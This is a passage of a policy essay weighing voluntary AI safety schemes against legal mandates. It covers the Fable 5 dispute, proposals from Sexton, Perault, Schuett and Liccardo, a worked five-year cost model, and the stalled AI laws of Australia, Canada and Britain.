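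Developers have released several more frontier models since July, and outsiders can't tell how many waited for approval. The administration finalized its testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement in a public records lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether participating developers can still share their models with other governments. The second question matters to UK AISI, which also tests models before release.

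A licensing law would at least have published criteria, and a company could appeal a refusal. Under the present arrangement, officials could favor one company over another, or give a political ally early access to a powerful model, without anyone outside finding out. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in a statute. CyberScoop reported that Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls in George W. Bush's administration, welcomed the end of the controls but criticized the policymaking as ad hoc and transactional. Kessler expects more rules on frontier releases, though he told the committee he doesn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

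A court could settle part of the dispute. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued in June to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. But Lutnick has withdrawn the controls, so the judge may decide there is nothing left to rule on. In that case, the next developer to receive such a letter would still not know whether it was lawful.

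## Should voluntary schemes come before mandates, after them or instead of them?

The Fable 5 dispute persuaded some people that Congress should write a law quickly. Others think legislators still know too little about AI safety to write a good one. Much of the disagreement is about timing. The four main positions are to start with voluntary schemes and legislate later, to legislate first, to rely on voluntary schemes instead of mandates, and to use both at once.

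### Voluntary schemes first

In October 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how it could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He instead created the body now called UK AISI, with £100 million of public money, so that officials could study the models (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025).

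One argument for trying voluntary schemes before mandates is that nobody has settled on good safety practice. If a law prescribes today's methods, companies may have to keep using them after better ones appear. For several years, for example, developers mostly taught models to refuse harmful requests by training them on people's ratings of their answers. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that changing how a model represents harmful behavior internally may work better. If a 2023 law had required the older method, it would have discouraged companies from trying the newer one.

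Supporters also argue that a voluntary period gives regulators time to learn skills they lack. Many leading safety researchers work for developers, which pay far more than governments do and give their staff full access to the models. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, want developers to start writing safety cases now because the methods will improve only with practice. But they warn against relying on these early attempts, and suggest that regulators may want to wait until they can tell developers clearly what they expect.

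Schuett and colleagues agree that practice is unsettled and that regulators lack expertise, yet they want a mandate from the start. Their law would set a broad principle, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and let each developer decide how to comply. Regulators and outside auditors would watch developers closely. As good practice emerged and the regulator gained staff, the requirements would become more specific. This is a good answer to Sunak, because his doubts were about writing detailed rules, and a general duty needs few of them. Schuett and colleagues also think a regulator can judge a developer's safety measures long before it could design them itself.

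They give three reasons not to rely on self-regulation in the meantime. Competition pushes developers to spend too little on safety, an accident could cost more than a developer can pay, and elected governments should have a say over a technology that may transform society.

A broad duty, however, is expensive to enforce, and companies cannot be sure what will satisfy it. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can afford this uncertainty, and accept that more detailed rules might be better if this or another of their assumptions is wrong. American nuclear regulation largely developed in the opposite direction, from concrete rules written by the government's own experts toward broader principles.

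Without enough skilled staff, a regulator could not challenge a developer's view of what is "acceptable", and the legal duty would achieve little more than a pledge. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a historical example in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories did little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors at first for thousands of mills. People who want voluntary schemes first can take this as a reason to build up UK AISI before passing a law. But the inspectors also needed the law, which gave them the right to enter a mill without the owner's consent.

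### A mandate first

Mike Sexton of Third Way, a center-left Washington think tank, wants the government to require every frontier model to pass a safety review before release. In *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), he objects that companies can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time, and says Americans would not tolerate this from makers of cars, medicines or nuclear plants.

Some harms also cannot be undone. A developer can switch off a chatbot that turns out to be dangerous, but it cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. If legislators act only after such a model causes harm, their law will come too late for that model.

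Sexton's third argument is that the government already controls releases without published rules. He thinks the order against Fable 5 followed a single report of a jailbreak rather than a systematic evaluation, and doubts that a similar report about OpenAI would have led to the same response. Kessler testified that the order did rest on an evaluation. Outsiders could more easily judge who was right under a statute with published criteria.

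In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises UK AISI but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when officials and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

Mandatory review would be hard to do well. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. Developers release frontier models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to approve a product. An overstretched agency would either hold up safe models or approve dangerous ones. Sexton concedes that a president could use mandatory review to block releases for reasons unrelated to safety. He would limit this danger by making decisions temporary and, where possible, reversible.

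He considers licensed private auditors as an alternative, but developers would pay them, so they might approve everything. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would make such auditors report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that the bill does not require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

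These difficulties are much smaller for mandatory documentation than for mandatory approval, because a regulator can see that a developer has published no test results without knowing how safe its model is. Schuett and colleagues want most requirements to stay general for now, but they think governments can already specify what kinds of information developers should report.

### Voluntary schemes instead of mandates

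Few participants reject every legal duty. Perault comes close. He would require only a short label of basic facts about each model and leave everything else voluntary. He fears that startups will face demands that differ from state to state, such as safety data in several, copyright information in one and warning labels in another. Large companies could afford to comply with all of them, so the laws would protect those companies from competition.

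Perault expects competition to produce useful disclosure without a law. He notes that search and social media companies began publishing reports on how they moderate content and what data governments request from them. He suggests that AI developers might similarly copy Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or try to improve on it. Several have published such policies, but the best-known ones, including Anthropic's, have since become looser.

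He also argues that the constitutional problem would remain if companies sent their documents only to the government. In one of the California cases he cites, the court held that free speech protections limit compulsory disclosures even when the public never sees them. That ruling could affect SB 53's confidential summaries, although the case concerned opinions about risks to children, and a court might treat summaries of test results differently.

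His worry about small companies is a stronger objection to laws that cover every developer than to SB 53, which exempts smaller developers from its heavier duties.

Mandates can make bad rules hard to change, which is the other common objection to them. Voluntary schemes can have the same problem, as NHTSA's slow revision of its star ratings showed.

### A legal floor with rankings above it

The fourth position is that mandates and voluntary schemes should serve different purposes. The law would set a minimum for every frontier developer, including those that don't care about their reputation, and rankings would reward companies that do more, much as crash standards and star ratings do for cars. A disclosure law would also help the rankers, because they could compare the same kinds of documents from every company.

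Perault's proposal also has this structure, with very low minimum requirements. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, would set them higher. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), he wants states to require a published safety framework with risk assessments and their results, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits.

Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, proposes a different combination in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (Liccardo, 2026). CAISI would identify the industry's best practice for each type of risk, such as cybersecurity, and name the models that achieve it. The developers of those models would be exempt from liability under state law for that type of risk. When developers found better methods, CAISI would raise the standard. Unlike in Ball's certification scheme, a government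 agency would set the standard and judge the models.

Liccardo's plan gives companies a financial reason to compete on safety, and its standard could keep up with the technology. But the best practice in an industry may still be inadequate. If every model readily helped with biological weapons, the developer of the least helpful one could win an exemption that would prevent its victims from suing under state law. Liccardo himself argues that model tests are too unreliable for conventional regulation, yet his plan would use those same tests to determine which companies get legal protection.

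Companies might treat a legal minimum as all they need to do. Not every company has done this so far, since Anthropic's recent system cards contain far more than SB 53 requires. A ranking can discourage companies from stopping at the minimum by giving no credit for what the law already requires.

### What the developers want

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five developers. Microsoft's dates from 2023, and the rest are from the past year or so.

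| Company | Government control over releases | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test models and block dangerous ones | Yes, with safeguards for independence such as random assignment of assessors |
| OpenAI | CAISI would lead testing; no position on whether it could block a model | Yes, in every state's law |
| Google | Developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Yearly, at first on whether a company followed its own process |
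| Microsoft | A regulator would license models and the data centers that train them | Part of licensing |
| Meta | No review before release | Not mentioned |

Four of the five accept some formal check before release, though Google would let developers do the certifying. Meta offers the government access to partly trained models and technical staff to help examine them. This access could reveal a danger earlier than a review just before release, but Meta argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed by even a month.

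OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism". States would pass closely matching laws, and Congress would later turn them into a national standard. Lehane shares Perault's fear that conflicting state laws would burden startups, but he wants to make the laws alike rather than do without them. He also writes that democratic governments, not only companies, should make critical decisions about frontier safety.

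OpenAI stands to benefit from a uniform law requiring a framework and system cards. It already publishes both, so the law would require little new work and could discourage individual states from asking for more. The company also opposed SB 53 before it passed. For both reasons, its support for similar laws in 2026 is weak evidence that developers would have agreed to a mandate earlier. Anthropic is more demanding about federal law, and opposes letting Congress override the states unless the national standard is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

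### A five-year example

A simple calculation shows what the choice between waiting and acting depends on. Suppose a government cares about the next five years and can pass a mandate now. A well-designed mandate is worth 10 units of benefit a year and a badly designed one is worth 2. The government does not know which it will get, and the odds are even. The expected value is

0.5 × (5 × 10) + 0.5 × (5 × 2) = 30.

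The government could instead spend the first year on a voluntary scheme worth 3 and use the time to learn how to write a good mandate. Let p be the probability that the legislature then passes it. If the legislature does not, the voluntary scheme continues at 3 a year. Waiting is worth

3 + p × (4 × 10) + (1 − p) × (4 × 3) = 15 + 28p.

Waiting is worth 15 + 28p and a mandate now is worth 30, so waiting is better if p is above about 54 percent. Waiting is worth 34.6 if p is 70 percent but only 23.4 if p is 30 percent, in which case the government should accept the risk of a mandate now.

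The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Assumption changed | Mandate now | Waiting | Waiting wins if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 15 + 28p | 54% |
| A bad mandate does harm, worth −4 a year | 15 | 15 + 28p | 0% |
| Legislators fix half of bad mandates after a year | 38 | 15 + 28p | 82% |
| Only three-quarters of later mandates are good | 30 | 15 + 20p | 75% |
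| The voluntary period lasts two years | 30 | 15 + 21p | 71% |
| Each voluntary year adds a 1% chance of losing 500 | 30 | −10 + 48p | 83% |

People who agree on every fact about voluntary schemes could still reach opposite conclusions about whether to wait for a good law. Someone who agrees with Perault that a bad mandate does real damage should be willing to wait even if a good law is unlikely, while someone who agrees with Sexton about irreversible harm should wait only if one is very likely.

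The fourth row matters most for the claim that governments need time to learn. If they learn nothing and a later mandate is still only 50 percent likely to be good, waiting is worth 15 + 12p, which is at most 27. Waiting is then the worse choice even if the legislature is certain to act. A voluntary period therefore has to produce knowledge, for example through testing agreements or published frameworks that officials study. A long delay also makes waiting the worse choice, because after three voluntary years a good mandate has only two years left to work and the total is at most 29.

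The model holds p fixed, although the voluntary scheme may change it. A pledge can make legislators see a law as less urgent, or it can show them that companies can comply. The model also leaves out that a pledge may lose value over time as companies loosen their promises. Nobody can yet measure the benefits of an AI safety law in units like these, so the model can help locate disagreements but not settle them.

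Governments also don't have to choose one option for everything. They could require developers to publish test results now and wait before setting limits on risk. They are probably less likely to design a bad mandate for publication than for risk limits, so they have less to gain by waiting to require publication.

### How safety frameworks became law

Safety frameworks are the best example of a voluntary practice becoming a legal duty. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. In the Seoul pledge of May 2024, more companies promised to publish frameworks, and Buhl and colleagues reported later that year that four companies had published one. California made frameworks compulsory for large developers in September 2025, and New York and Illinois passed similar laws.

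Supporters of trying voluntary schemes first would have predicted roughly this. Companies tried out a new kind of document, and legislators could see its contents and gaps before requiring it. By the time the law took effect, the leading developers already had staff who knew how to write such documents.

California's SB 53 made only part of the Seoul pledge law. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework but imposes no general duty to hold back a model whose risks are too high. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The publication requirement was easier to enact, perhaps because the large companies were already publishing frameworks.

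That result can support either side. Without the voluntary frameworks, California might have had no frontier law after the veto. But because the frameworks already existed and companies had accepted them, legislators may have found it easier to settle for disclosure.

The European Union followed a different order, closer to the one Schuett and colleagues recommend. In 2024 it passed general duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. A year later, the code of practice added the details, including a safety framework much like those the developers had already written. The companies' experience still shaped how they could comply, but they knew throughout that the duty was coming. The EU had agreed on its law before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul pledge cannot have caused it.

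### Australia, Canada and Britain

In three other countries, the government introduced or endorsed a voluntary scheme and promised a law to go with it.

| Country | Voluntary scheme | Planned law | What happened to the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Ten guardrails, September 2024 | Ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI | Government set the plan aside in December 2025 |
| Canada | Code for advanced generative AI, September 2023 | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Bill lapsed in January 2025 |
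| Britain | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Binding requirements for the most powerful models | No bill by early December 2026 |

Australia planned to follow a voluntary scheme with a mandate. In September 2024 it published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, mainly for organizations building or using AI products, and on the same day proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses. Nine of the ten mandatory guardrails closely matched the voluntary ones, so a company that adopted the standard early would have been mostly ready for the law. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, recommended pausing the mandatory plan until officials had checked which risks existing laws already covered. The government's National AI Plan that December relied on existing laws instead and promised an AI safety institute. Companies that had prepared for the mandate may have benefited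 from better practices, but they might be slower to prepare the next time a government promises a law.

In Canada, the government presented its voluntary code as a stopgap until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Signatories, including Cohere and BlackBerry, agreed to measures such as assessing risks and testing their systems. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bill died when the government prorogued Parliament, which ends a session and kills unfinished bills. Parliament never voted to reject the act. Faveri, Shank and colleagues thought it unlikely to return in the same form, though they saw signs of a new bill on trust and data privacy. For a developer estimating the chance that a law will follow a voluntary code, the parliamentary calendar and the next election can matter as much as whether ministers sincerely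 want one.

In February 2024, Rishi Sunak's government in Britain predicted that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems, but did not propose any. Labour won the July election after promising binding regulation for the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models. In a 2025 statement published by the UK Parliament, a minister described the planned law as "highly targeted" and said it would build on the Seoul commitments. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have delayed the law because they feared losing foreign investment, particularly from the United States.

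By May 2026 the plan had become unclear. When an MP asked how the government was ensuring responsible AI development, Narayan pointed to UK AISI, the growing business of checking AI products, and regulation of how people use AI, according to Westminster Brief. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The same month the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

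On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement that frontier models be independently tested before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he feared Britain would lose access to the most advanced models. Officials also worry that UK AISI could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator is created. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

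Reynolds has a point about bargaining power, but it hardly applies to a duty to publish. The leading developers are American and Chinese, and Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain lacks the EU's ability to shape markets. A company facing a difficult British test could release its model elsewhere first. However, frontier developers already write frameworks and reports for California, and sending the same documents to London would take them little extra work. Britain could copy the publication duty in SB 53 without giving developers much reason to leave.

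In the meantime, Britain depends on AI developers' goodwill. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, calls the existing safeguards "imperfect and fragile" and warns that the government lacks the powers to intervene in a crisis, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

None of the three promised laws arrived on schedule, so governments should be cautious about assuming a high p. The voluntary schemes may not have caused the delays, since governments in many countries became keener on AI investment in 2025 and the laws might have stalled even if no company had signed anything. Some of the planned laws might also have been bad. But in each country the voluntary scheme remained in place, so ministers could postpone the law without leaving developers entirely without guidance.

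### Making the second step happen

A government that starts with a voluntary scheme can try to make a mandate more likely to follow, for example by drafting or even passing the law in advance and leaving it to take effect later. This fails if ministers can decline to bring the law into force. In 2017 the British Parliament passed a law requiring commercial pornography sites to check their users' ages, but left the start date to ministers, who delayed the checks several times and dropped them in October 2019. Similar checks became compulsory only in July 2025, under a different act.

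A date written into the statute is harder to avoid. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on the day the AI Act had set, although lawmakers postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems. A later legislature can still change a fixed date, but supporters of delay have to win a vote to do it.

Another option is a trigger, which brings in a mandate if companies fail to keep a pledge. European carmakers faced something close to this. In 1998 their trade association promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometer by 2008, and the European Commission warned that it would consider legislation if they fell short. The 2008 average was about 154 grams. The EU passed a binding limit of 130 grams in 2009 but phased it in between 2012 and 2015, so it took full effect 17 years after the pledge.

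The carmakers' pledge included a number that officials could check. "Acceptable risk" from an AI model has no such number, so a trigger would have to depend on something simpler. For example, a statute could require an official audit of any large developer that had not published an independent auditor's report by a certain date. The Joint Commitment does not require signatories to publish their auditors' findings, so it would not guarantee the reports this trigger depends on.

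It also matters who faces the mandate when one company breaks the pledge. If the law then applies to every developer, the careful companies have a reason to press the careless one to comply, but if they fail, they are regulated despite keeping the pledge. If it applies only to the company that broke the pledge, each developer has a reason to comply whatever the others do, which would reduce the temptation to rely on others to prevent regulation. Triggering the mandate based on the number of incidents companies report would be a mistake because it would encourage them to report fewer.

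Sunset dates deal with the opposite problem, a bad law that stays in force too long, by ending the law after a set period unless legislators renew it. Suppose the mandate in the five-year example expires after two years, and that legislators always let a bad one lapse into a voluntary scheme worth 3 a year but renew a good one with probability s. The mandate is then worth 21 + 10.5s, which exceeds the original 30 only if s is above about 86 percent. The sunset does little good here because the voluntary scheme is worth only slightly more than a bad law and much less than a good one. A compulsory review that leads legislators to repair the law would be better, as the "fix" row in the earlier table shows.

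Buhl and colleagues describe a more gradual sequence. A regulator could first require developers to submit a safety case for each frontier model, but it would have no power to punish them for a weak one or stop the release. Officials would learn to judge safety cases, and would gain enforcement powers only if evidence emerged that future models posed a serious risk.

This would give the government information from the start, which a voluntary scheme cannot guarantee, without making an inexperienced regulator responsible for approving models. It depends on safety cases being useful, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge there is little empirical evidence that they work, although practitioners in other industries mostly think they do. Critics warn that a polished argument can create false confidence. The legislature would also have to decide in advance what evidence would trigger the stronger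 powers, so that the regulator and the developer are not still arguing about it when a dangerous model is ready for release.
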